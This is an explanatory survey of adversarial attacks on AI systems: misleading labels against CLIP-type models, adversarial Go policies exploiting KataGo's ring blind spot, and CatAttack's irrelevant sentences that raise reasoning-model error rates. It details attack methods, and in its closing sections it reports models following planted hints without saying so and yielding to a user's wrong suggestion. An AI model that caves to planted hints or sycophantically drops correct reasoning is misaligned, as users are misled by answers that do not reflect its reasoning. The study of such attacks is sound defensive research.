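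The LLaVA results suggest that a better language model can reduce the problem. LLaVA passes the output of an image network to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Both versions in the table use the same CLIP image network that did badly on its own, but the version with the larger language model was far more accurate. The image network must therefore pass on enough information for a better language model to identify the object. Training data also matters. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one CLIP-type design that differed only in the image collection used for training, and accuracy ranged from 68.39 to 91.82 per cent.

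### The 2026 audit

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) brought these tests together in an audit of 22 vision-language models: four standard CLIP models, six "robust CLIP" models trained further against small perturbations, four SigLIP2 models, four PaliGemma 2 models (which pair a SigLIP image network with a language model), and four BLIP-2 models. The audit covered three tasks: naming the object in a picture, marking which pixels belong to it, and answering questions about it.

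The difficult images came from three sources. Some had misleading labels, either physically attached to objects in 1,000 photographs or added digitally to ImageNet pictures. Others came from ImageNet-A. The team made the rest with an image generator, searching for text prompts that produced pictures of animals that classifiers misclassify, such as one describing two green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. The search started with 20 prompts per animal and recombined and altered them over eight generations, favouring those whose pictures caused the most errors while still resembling the animal. The classifier misclassified more than 84 per cent of the resulting pictures.

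Jia and colleagues used a CLIP score to measure whether a picture still resembled the animal. This is a weak check because CLIP was one of the models under test, and a picture it misclassifies may also get an unreliable score. The search also selected for errors, so some loss of accuracy was inevitable.

In the naming task, standard CLIP identified 38.25 per cent of the generated animals. The robust CLIP models scored 34.17 per cent on ImageNet-A and 31.6 per cent on the photographs with physical labels, worse than standard CLIP on each. SigLIP2 did best on nearly every test. The team left BLIP-2 out of this task because it does not classify by matching pictures to phrases.

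SigLIP2 was also the most reliable on the other two tasks. Misleading text had relatively little effect on how well BLIP-2 marked out objects, but BLIP-2 did this poorly even without such text. Software produced many of the reference answers for these two tasks. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers for ImageNet-A and the generated animals, and another program outlined the objects. Some apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the reference answers. The naming results on ImageNet-A are more reliable because people checked those labels.

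Jia and colleagues also examined which parts of a picture influenced the models most. A misleading label shifted standard CLIP's attention from the object to the text. Robust CLIP's attention was more spread out, but the text still affected it. In standard CLIP, a few attention heads, components that each weigh parts of the picture against one another, responded especially strongly to writing. Removing those heads might reduce the errors caused by misleading labels, but the team found no comparable heads behind the errors on ImageNet-A or the generated animals.

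### Does training against small perturbations make things worse?

The robust CLIP result is the audit's most surprising finding, and Jia and colleagues conclude from it that this kind of training can amplify natural weaknesses. The evidence for a general rule is thin, because all six robust models are versions of CLIP made with two training methods. The audit includes no SigLIP2 model trained the same way, so it cannot show whether a newer model would have the same loss.

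It is also unclear how much of the loss is specific to difficult images. Jia and colleagues say that robust CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet is comparable to standard CLIP's, but also that robust versions often do worse on standard tests. If robust CLIP is somewhat worse at everything, its lower score on ImageNet-A is less surprising.

Older evidence points in the same direction but adds little. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68 per cent on ImageNet-A, against 2.17 per cent for the standard version. The difference is about 37 of the 7,500 photographs, and both versions misclassified almost all of them.

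One of Song and colleagues' experiments found the opposite. They generated digits to fool one network and tested them on two versions of another. The adversarially trained version read 93.7 per cent correctly and the ordinary version 92.7 per cent. When the digits also contained a little added noise, accuracy fell to 84.9 and 73.8 per cent respectively. The wider gap is what one would expect, since adversarial training is designed to resist noise.

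The studies support the narrower conclusion that training against small perturbations does not reliably protect a model from other ordinary-looking images. In the audit, it made the CLIP models worse on some of them. Anyone choosing a model trained this way should test it on natural photographs and misleading labels as well as on perturbations.

### Shortcuts and non-robust features

Two explanations of these failures start from the observation that training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the labels, even if people would consider it irrelevant.

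Geirhos and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that classifiers often rely on shortcut features. Cows often stand in green pastures, for example, so a model can learn to use grass as a sign of a cow. Hendrycks and colleagues found many examples in ImageNet-A, where classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. They also tested a classifier on several frames from a video of a swimming alligator, and its prediction changed to a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

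Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that pictures contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let F(x) be the strength of some feature in picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y·F(x) is positive. It is useful but non-robust if that average becomes negative once an attacker may add the worst possible change δ, of size at most ε, to every picture:

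average of y·F(x) > 0, but average of min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·F(x + δ) < 0

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures very slightly so that a classifier assigned them to another class, then labelled them as that class. To a person, nearly all the labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures still did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify normal pictures.

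The two explanations lead to different predictions about which images will fool a model and what will help. If shortcuts cause the errors, the picture should contain a visible cue, such as a background or a label, and removing it should correct the answer. Training on pictures where the shortcut and the object don't appear together should help, but training against small perturbations should not, because a snowy background still looks snowy when each pixel changes by a few shades. Such training could even increase errors by removing other clues and making the model rely more on the background.

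If non-robust features cause these errors, a person may see nothing in the image that explains them. Perturbations made for one model should often fool others that have learned the same patterns. Adversarial training should reduce the problem but somewhat lower accuracy on ordinary images, because it teaches the model to ignore patterns that were helping it.

The errors caused by misleading labels fit the shortcut explanation well. Covering the writing raised CLIP's accuracy from 33.85 to 99.22 per cent, and vulnerability varied widely with the training data. Training CLIP to resist perturbations did not prevent these errors, which also fits the explanation.

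Errors on ImageNet-A are harder to explain. The background errors seem to come from shortcuts, and photographs chosen to fool one design also fooled others, as one would expect if models learn the same shortcuts from the same data. But some of the photographs may be difficult because of clutter or an unusual angle. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained to rely less on texture, another suspected shortcut, and its score rose by only 0.13 points. Model size seems to matter as well as data. SigLIP-B and SigLIP-L learned from the same number of images, yet the larger model scored 31 points higher on ImageNet-A, although it also worked with sharper pictures.

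Song and colleagues' digits contain no background or writing that could explain the errors, which makes an invisible pattern more plausible. But an ordinary network with the same design as the target classified most of the digits correctly, so these errors seem to depend on what one particular network had learned. Neither explanation covers all the cases, and a defence aimed at only one will not prevent the other kind of error.

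## Legal Go moves that beat superhuman programs

Image classifiers at best roughly match people, so their mistakes on some photographs are not very surprising. The best Go programs are much stronger than any human player, and they learned by playing against an opponent that was trying to win. An attacker also has very little freedom, since a player can only place a stone or pass. Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, although beginners can beat the attacking program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

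### The rules that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board with 19 lines in each direction. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty, and then removes its stones from the board.

A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe, or "alive", because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group is "dead" if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board. Players often leave dead stones in place because capturing them takes extra moves.

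The game ends when both players pass in a row. In the matches described here, each player scores a point for every stone they have on the board and for every empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. A rule called superko forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position, which stops games from going on forever.

### How KataGo chooses a move

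KataGo's neural network takes in a position and produces two main outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being the best one, and the value is an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo then uses these outputs to search through possible continuations, adding one position at a time to a tree. At a position x where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move that leads to the position c with the highest

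V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average value of c and the positions already explored after it. π(c) is the probability the policy gives the move, S is the number of positions explored from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has hardly explored. On the opponent's turn, the search follows the reply that looks worst for KataGo.

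Each step of the search is called a visit, and after using all its visits KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 128 visits per move, and that with 4,096 it is much stronger than the best human players.

The network learned through self-play, in which KataGo played many games against itself and the network learned to predict both the winner and the moves that the search had chosen. An idealised form of self-play leads in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice self-play can cycle through strategies that each lose to another, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that this problem fades as Go players get stronger.

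### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program, the adversary, against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the team wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The team needed to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice, as anyone who downloads the program can, but did not use the network's weights directly.

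The adversary searches much as KataGo does, but it predicts its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, where an ordinary program would use its own. Its search therefore finds moves that work against KataGo, even if a competent player could easily punish them.

An untrained network loses almost every game against KataGo, which makes it hard to learn what works. The team therefore started with an early version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough. Later they also gave KataGo more search visits per move.

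This training first produced the pass attack. The adversary secures one corner and scatters some stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo controls most of the area. KataGo passes, then the adversary passes, which ends the game. KataGo gets no points for empty spaces in areas that still contain the adversary's stones, so it loses. The attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. After KataGo's last move on the board in a sample of 250 games, its network predicted an average win of about 134 points, although the adversary was one move from winning by about 86.

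A Go player might say that KataGo really won, because people agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was set to use, and that no other rules were more common in its training. The reply is sound, but a weakness that depends on how a program counts dead stones is not very interesting.

This weakness was also easy to fix. The attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also wrote a version of KataGo that could not pass when passing might still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. They then trained a new adversary against this version, and it found another weakness that has proved much harder to remove.

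### The cyclic attack, move by move

In the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a group of stones that forms a closed ring, and the adversary captures the whole group. In a typical game described by Wang and colleagues, the adversary played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

White's opening was poor, and before move 10 KataGo's estimated chance of winning was already above 90 per cent. A strong human player in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which any experienced player would have considered dead. Elsewhere White stayed near the edges and let KataGo dominate the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect this helps White later, because KataGo often does not respond to moves in an area where it is already strong.

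KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around the small group. At move 74 White began to surround the ring from the outside, which took more than 100 moves. Throughout that time KataGo could have saved its stones and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues say that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move.

White closed the ring's last way out at move 189. The game continued for another 109 moves, but the loss of the ring had already decided it. In games like this, KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

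### How well it works

The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 95.7 per cent against the version with restrictions on passing. Wang and colleagues estimate that training it took about 14 per cent of the computing used for KataGo.

Giving KataGo more time to search helps but doesn't stop the attack. The adversary won 82 per cent of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move and 72 per cent of another 50 with ten million. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from lost games in which KataGo still had a winning move. Even after searching each position for a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

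Search has this limit because it relies on the same network to evaluate positions. If the network rates the ring as safe until just before the capture, the search has to look almost that far ahead to find the mistake. The adversary seems to have learned to make that harder. In 25 games that an earlier version won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 games that the final version won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4.

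The adversary also beats programs it has not trained against, though much less often. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat either program.

People can adapt the attack better than the adversary can. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they were searching with 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several leading programs, including China's FineArt.

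Pelrine even won after giving the server bot nine handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone advantage when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. According to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, Shin had five hours for the deciding game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and the game was a steady contest over territory without major fighting in the middle. Pelrine and Shin faced different versions of KataGo running under different conditions, so the handicaps give only a rough idea of how much more a player can gain from the ring than from playing well.

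The adversary is a weak player. A team member new to Go beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In those games its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, which put it at some disadvantage against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary did poorly even against some older versions of KataGo.

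The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. This circle shows that the adversary exploits a specific mistake, and that self-play can fail to remove such circles even when it produces superhuman play.

### In what sense the play looks ordinary

Every move in a cyclic attack is legal, so checking moves individually would not block any of them. The play as a whole looks odd to a person, but a Go player would probably mistake the adversary for a beginner. Weak play is a poor warning sign because beginners often play KataGo and lose.

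KataGo's network misses the danger to the ring, but an amateur looking at the whole board would see that the ring needed protection. The cyclic attack therefore differs from cases in which each part looks harmless and a human reviewer could not see the danger either.

Lan and others tried an attack closer to a small perturbation, which Wang and colleagues discuss. They added two carefully chosen moves to a board, and KataGo then played badly when it had fewer than 50 visits. The added moves hardly changed which side was winning. But the altered record showed KataGo having just chosen a poor move itself, and an attacker who could force that would have easier ways to win. The cyclic adversary doesn't need to force KataGo's moves, because it plays from the normal starting position.

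Mistakes are also easier to confirm in Go than on unrestricted images, which are hard to study because people have to vote on the correct labels. The rest of the game provides strong evidence of whether KataGo misjudged a position.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go to be a good setting for building a defence, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the cyclic attack is simple enough to explain to a novice. They wanted a program that would never make a losing mistake that a person would avoid, and they wanted training an attacker against it to take a lot of compute.

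They tested KataGo after its developer had added hand-picked positions to its training, another version after nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new program with a different type of network. The original adversary won few or none of its games against any of these programs, but newly trained attackers beat them all:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's share of computing |
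|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, next attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, next attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
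| Nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The visits are those of the defending program. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker with that used to train its target, including any earlier programs that either was built on. By this measure the original adversary's share was 10 per cent, less than Wang and colleagues had estimated. The shares do not show how much computing an attack needs relative to a defence, because most of KataGo's training went into learning to play Go in general.

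### Hand-picked positions and the gift attack

In December 2022 David Wu, who created KataGo, selected positions from the adversary's games and started about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from them. Wu spent several hours choosing similar groups with different numbers of liberties or eyes, so that the network would learn to tell them apart. Players later found other kinds of ring, and the share of self-play games started from selected positions grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

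After this training, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits by May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still captured a ring, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on KataGo's network from December 2023. One of their attackers again used a ring, but another found the gift attack, which doesn't involve one. The adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo needlessly gives up two of its own. KataGo then needs to capture a stone in return, but the superko rule forbids that move because it would recreate an earlier position, so a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life.

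KataGo's mistake is strange because its network receives information about which moves superko forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. Superko seldom affects which move is best, so self-play may have done little to train the network to account for it here. More search makes the gift attack much less effective, unlike the strongest cyclic attacks.

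Wu added positions from both new attacks in February 2024. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 per cent to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which captured a larger, oblong ring and won 75 per cent of games. They started from the attacker of May 2023 and trained it for about 293 more GPU-days (days of work by a single graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's network. Someone who already has one working attack can therefore adapt it to a new version with less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the network.

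### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add a new attack to the training only after somebody had found it. Tseng and colleagues automated this process. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. About 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general skill.

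KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95 per cent of the time with 256 visits, and it could still beat earlier ones. But after the ninth round, the next attacker won most of its games at 4,096 visits. All the attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People would find these variations equally easy to defend against, but learning to handle one did not reliably prepare KataGo for another.

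The separately trained attacker is a fairer test because a real attacker would not have access to the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings. It learned its own cyclic attack and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo considerably harder to beat when it could search for longer, at least for an attacker with that much training.

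Hardening KataGo weakened its ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original beat the hardened version in 66 per cent of games. Training time devoted to rings can weaken the rest of a program's play, although playing Go well and being hard to exploit do not conflict in principle, because a perfect player would do both.

Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A defender can therefore deal with a known attack using relatively little computing, but preparing for unknown attacks also requires the computing to find them first.

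### Rare positions or the wrong kind of network?

Wu, who posts online as lightvector, suggested an explanation in a forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go*. The network may judge whether a group is safe by doing something like starting at one stone and moving along the group in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches each end. Because a ring has no end, the network would go round it repeatedly and count the same liberties several times, so a group in serious danger would appear very safe.

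Wu estimates that this method gives the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of natural game data. Large rings are rare, and many are safe anyway, so self-play puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method. The simple count resembles a shortcut feature in an image classifier. Wu had noticed a few years earlier that several programs misjudged rings, but nobody had built an opponent that created them on purpose.

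In another thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, lightvector said that this account of what happens inside the network was "definitely" not proven. But there is good evidence that the ring itself matters. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which changing the colour of one or two stones completed or broke a ring. The change had almost no effect on the score, the best move or the safety of any group, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. A few parts of the network responded strongly to the change, and training on cyclic positions altered those same parts. The adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, which are also the sizes on which it builds rings.

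The alternative explanation is that the weakness comes from the type of network. KataGo and the other programs known to have the weakness probably all used convolutional networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Information about a distant part of a group has to pass through many layers, so such a network might have difficulty recognising that a long chain of stones forms a loop.

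Tseng and colleagues tested this idea with a vision transformer, a network in which each layer can relate any part of the board to any other. They trained it from scratch through self-play. With 32,768 visits per move, it won two of three games against professionals, and the team rates it just short of superhuman on its website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

The transformer was still vulnerable to rings. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer had 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The extra training took a lot of compute, about 409 GPU-days compared with 563 for the transformer itself. But the aim was to test whether a different network would remove the weakness, and the weakness remained.

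Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely cause of the weakness and that convolutional networks did not cause it. A program that trains only against a copy of itself gets little practice with positions that neither side tends to create. Wu's training supports this view, since even a tiny share of games with rings made KataGo much better at handling them.

But rarity cannot be the whole explanation. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played almost a fifth of its training games against attackers that built rings, and it still misjudged new kinds of ring. It seems to have learned to deal with particular rings without learning what they have in common. The network's design could contribute to that. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, and they mention a network combining transformer and convolutional designs that was more robust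 than a purely convolutional one, though still vulnerable. The best-supported explanation is that self-play does little to teach either type of network about rings, and current training methods then correct the mistake for one kind of ring at a time.

### More varied opponents and newer networks

If self-play is too narrow, a program might do better by training against many different opponents. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained this way in a league of programs, some of them trained to find weaknesses in the others. Both Go studies recommend such methods, but neither tested one. The nine-round experiment was a limited version, because each attacker developed from the previous one and all of them ended up using rings. Tseng and colleagues think that more efficient ways of finding attacks would allow a defender to train against a much wider range. They also suggest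 letting the defending program keep learning while an attacker probes it, since their attackers could practise against a target that never changed.

KataGo has changed considerably since these experiments, in which the newest target was the May 2024 network. The project announced strong new networks on its page in March and April 2026, and the March network learned mostly from the project's public training data. A transformer version was also available by August 2026. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that the transformer version makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but does not mention rings.

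The earlier experiments cannot show how well these networks would resist a newly trained attacker. Switching to a transformer is unlikely to be enough by itself, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness. Networks trained on KataGo's recent games also get far more examples of rings than the version Wang and colleagues attacked, which should help against the kinds already found. But each time Wu added known attacks to the training, researchers found another ring that worked, so they would need to test the newer networks against new attackers before considering the problem solved.

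## Irrelevant sentences that cause reasoning errors

Adding a single sentence to a mathematics problem can sometimes make a language model get it wrong, even when the sentence doesn't change the correct answer. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, tested three such sentences: a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, advice to save at least 20 per cent of one's earnings, and a question asking whether the answer might be around 175. The attack, called CatAttack, became known for the cat sentence, although that sentence had the weakest effect in the team's results.

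### Earlier tests with irrelevant text

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta and colleagues studied a network that answered questions about tables by choosing operations such as "next", "last" and "min". They found certain words pushed the network towards an operation even when they had nothing to do with the question. Together, four meaningless phrases built from such words lowered its accuracy from 33.5 to 3.3 per cent. Phrases built from words with little influence lowered it only to 27.1 per cent, so most of the damage came from the choice of words rather than from adding text.

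*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems with irrelevant information added. The added information sharply reduced models' accuracy. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-NoOp with a larger benchmark, GSM-Symbolic. GSM-NoOp uses details that look relevant but don't affect the answer, such as the size of fruit that the model only has to count. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) lists GSM-Symbolic among at least five benchmarks that now test models with distracting or altered problems.

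These arithmetic benchmarks add details to particular problems. CatAttack looks for sentences that work on any problem, so an attacker can add one without reading the problem or knowing the answer.

### How CatAttack found its sentences

Rajeev and colleagues wanted to attack reasoning models, but these write out long working before they answer, which makes them slow and expensive to test thousands of times. The team therefore searched for attacks that worked on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and then tried them on DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model from the same developer.

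The researchers started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 already got wrong. For each of the rest, GPT-4o suggested text to put before or after the problem and checked that the meaning had not changed. V3 then answered the altered problem, and another model compared its answer with the correct one. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o revised the text and tried again, up to 20 times. This produced a wrong answer on 574 of the 1,618 problems, or 35 per cent.

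Automatic checking marked R1's answers wrong on 114 of the 574 altered problems, about 20 per cent. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, failed on about half of the altered problems it was given. People who reviewed R1's 114 apparent errors found that only 60 per cent of those problems had kept their original meaning, and that R1's answer was wrong in about 80 per cent of that group. R1 therefore made about 55 genuine errors, roughly half the automatic count.

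The team then chose three sentences that did not depend on the problem. Fixed sentences largely avoid the labelling difficulty, because a fact about cats clearly does not change the answer to an algebra problem.

### What the error rates show

Rajeev and colleagues tested the three sentences on 225 problems from nine sources, running each model six times on the original and altered versions. They divided the error rate with a sentence by the error rate without it:

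| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Suggested number | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

The study calls these ratios attack success rates, but they measure the "multiplicative increase in error rate", not the share of attempts that succeed. This definition comes from *CatAttack*, a code page by Collinear AI, where several of the researchers work.

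For R1, the error rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. The paper's summary describes the result as an increase of more than 300 per cent, but a tripling is an increase of 200 per cent. The new rate is 300 per cent of the old one for R1, and only 283 per cent for the smaller model. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* makes the same mistake, describing the change as both "threefold" and "300 percent more errors".

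The way the team counted failures matters more than the wording. The 4.5 per cent counts a problem as failed if *any* of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the attack three chances. Suppose a model gets each problem wrong 1.5 per cent of the time whatever anyone adds to it. The chance of at least one error in three independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4 per cent

This is almost exactly the reported figure. The smaller model's error rate without the irrelevant sentences was about 2.83 per cent. The same calculation gives 8.3 per cent for that model, and the reported figure is 8.0 per cent.

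In practice, three attempts would add fewer errors than this, because models tend to fail on the same hard problems each time. Rajeev and colleagues tried to control for random errors by running each original problem ten times, but they don't say whether the 1.5 per cent is the average error rate per run or the share of problems that went wrong at least once. If it is the average, repeated attempts could account for much of the tripling. If it is the share, the original problems had more chances to fail than the altered ones, so the comparison understates the effect. A fairer test would run the original problem as many times as the altered versions and count failures in the same way.

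The results for single sentences are easier to interpret. If the table lists the sentences in the order the paper introduces them, the cat fact made no difference to R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter. According to the paper's summary, however, this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The other two sentences seem to have somewhat affected R1, but the numbers are small. An error rate of 1.5 per cent is about three problems in 225, so doubling it adds only three or four.

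A later version of the study used a larger sample. According to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary by the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases, the team added the sentences to 1,000 school-level problems, and some models became up to 700 per cent more likely to answer wrongly. The summary gives no starting error rates, so this could still be a small number of extra mistakes.

### Longer answers

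The sentences can also make a model write much more, which costs its operator money even when the answer is correct. Rajeev and colleagues measured how often the answer to an altered problem was longer than the answer to the original by a given factor:

| Model | Over 1.5 times as long | Over twice as long | Over 4 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
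| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.17% | 32.5% | 15.33% |

These figures also lack a control. A reasoning model's answers to the same question vary in length between runs, and the study does not report how often a second answer to the original problem would exceed these limits. The irrelevant sentences therefore caused only part of the growth in length, and the size of that part is unknown. The first version of the study gives no error rates for the two OpenAI models.

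### Distraction and anchoring

The cat fact could cause errors only by distracting the model, whereas the suggested number could pull it towards a particular wrong answer. Psychologists call the second effect anchoring.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses notation that helps separate anchoring from distraction. Let π(i | q) be the probability that a model gives answer i to question q, and let π(i | q, H) be the same probability after a hint H suggests i. Anchoring makes π(i | q, H) higher than π(i | q). Distraction lowers the probability of the correct answer without favouring any particular wrong one. CatAttack's error rates count all wrong answers alike, so they can't show how much each effect contributed.

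One problem asked R1 for the values of k for which a function changes direction on an interval that depends on k. R1 originally answered correctly. When advice about saving money was added to the problem, R1 failed to require that the whole interval lie where the function is defined, so its range for k was too wide. Nothing in the final answer refers to money, so R1 might have made the same mistake without the advice.

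The other problem asked for the length of a triangle's side, which is 61. When the problem also asked whether the answer might be around 175, R1 made an error, arrived at 94 and noticed a contradiction. It then answered 175, explaining that the problem had suggested a number around that. This took 16,420 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), compared with 2,346 for the original problem.

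A third example from the paper seems to contain a misprint. The task is to find Bob's weight, and the model's answer reportedly changed from 171.43 to 160 pounds after the same suggestion. But 160 is correct, so the two numbers are probably in the wrong order. The suggestion would then have moved the answer from 160 to 171.43, close to 175.

### What happens inside a distracted model

Language models use attention to weigh earlier pieces of text as they write the next one. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares correct and incorrect answers from a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on arithmetic problems with misleading text added. The model gave far more attention to the added text when it answered incorrectly. This is consistent with the text distracting the model but doesn't prove it, since a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong might also give more attention to irrelevant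 text.

Unrelated text can have a small effect even when no long reasoning is involved. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score most models tested gave the correct next word. Related text sometimes helped. For example, Llama-3.1-8B initially favoured "love" and "football" when asked to complete a sentence about the language of Argentina, but a sentence about the language of Russia made it more likely to answer Spanish.

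In arithmetic problems, related details do more harm than an unrelated sentence, such as one about cats, because the model has to select which quantities to use. *DAGGER* (2026) reports tests on Bengali word problems with three kinds of distracting detail. Quantities belonging to other people or things in the story caused the most errors, with error rates between 46 and 94 per cent depending on the model.

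### What happens when a model follows a hint

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the source of anchoring inside Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with an irrelevant number in the prompt, and subtracted the score for the option matching that number from the score for the correct option. A smaller difference means a stronger pull towards the irrelevant number. They then traced which internal connections affected the difference, and found that largely the same ones carried the effect whether the number was too high or too low. This suggests that a model has one mechanism for both.

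In reasoning models, the effect can build up over many steps. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers took reasoning that had followed a hint without mentioning it, copied its opening sentences into answers to the same questions without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model arrived at the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often marks where a model reconsiders, also appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint. A reader of the reasoning might therefore find no single step that looks wrong.

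Some sentences in a model's reasoning affect its answer more than others. To find them, *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) cuts the reasoning off just before a sentence, lets the model finish it many times, and measures how the share of correct answers changes when the sentence is included. In one example, a user asks what happens at tectonic plate boundaries and suggests a wrong answer after mentioning that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village. The model starts with correct reasoning but ends up agreeing with the user.

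### Defences

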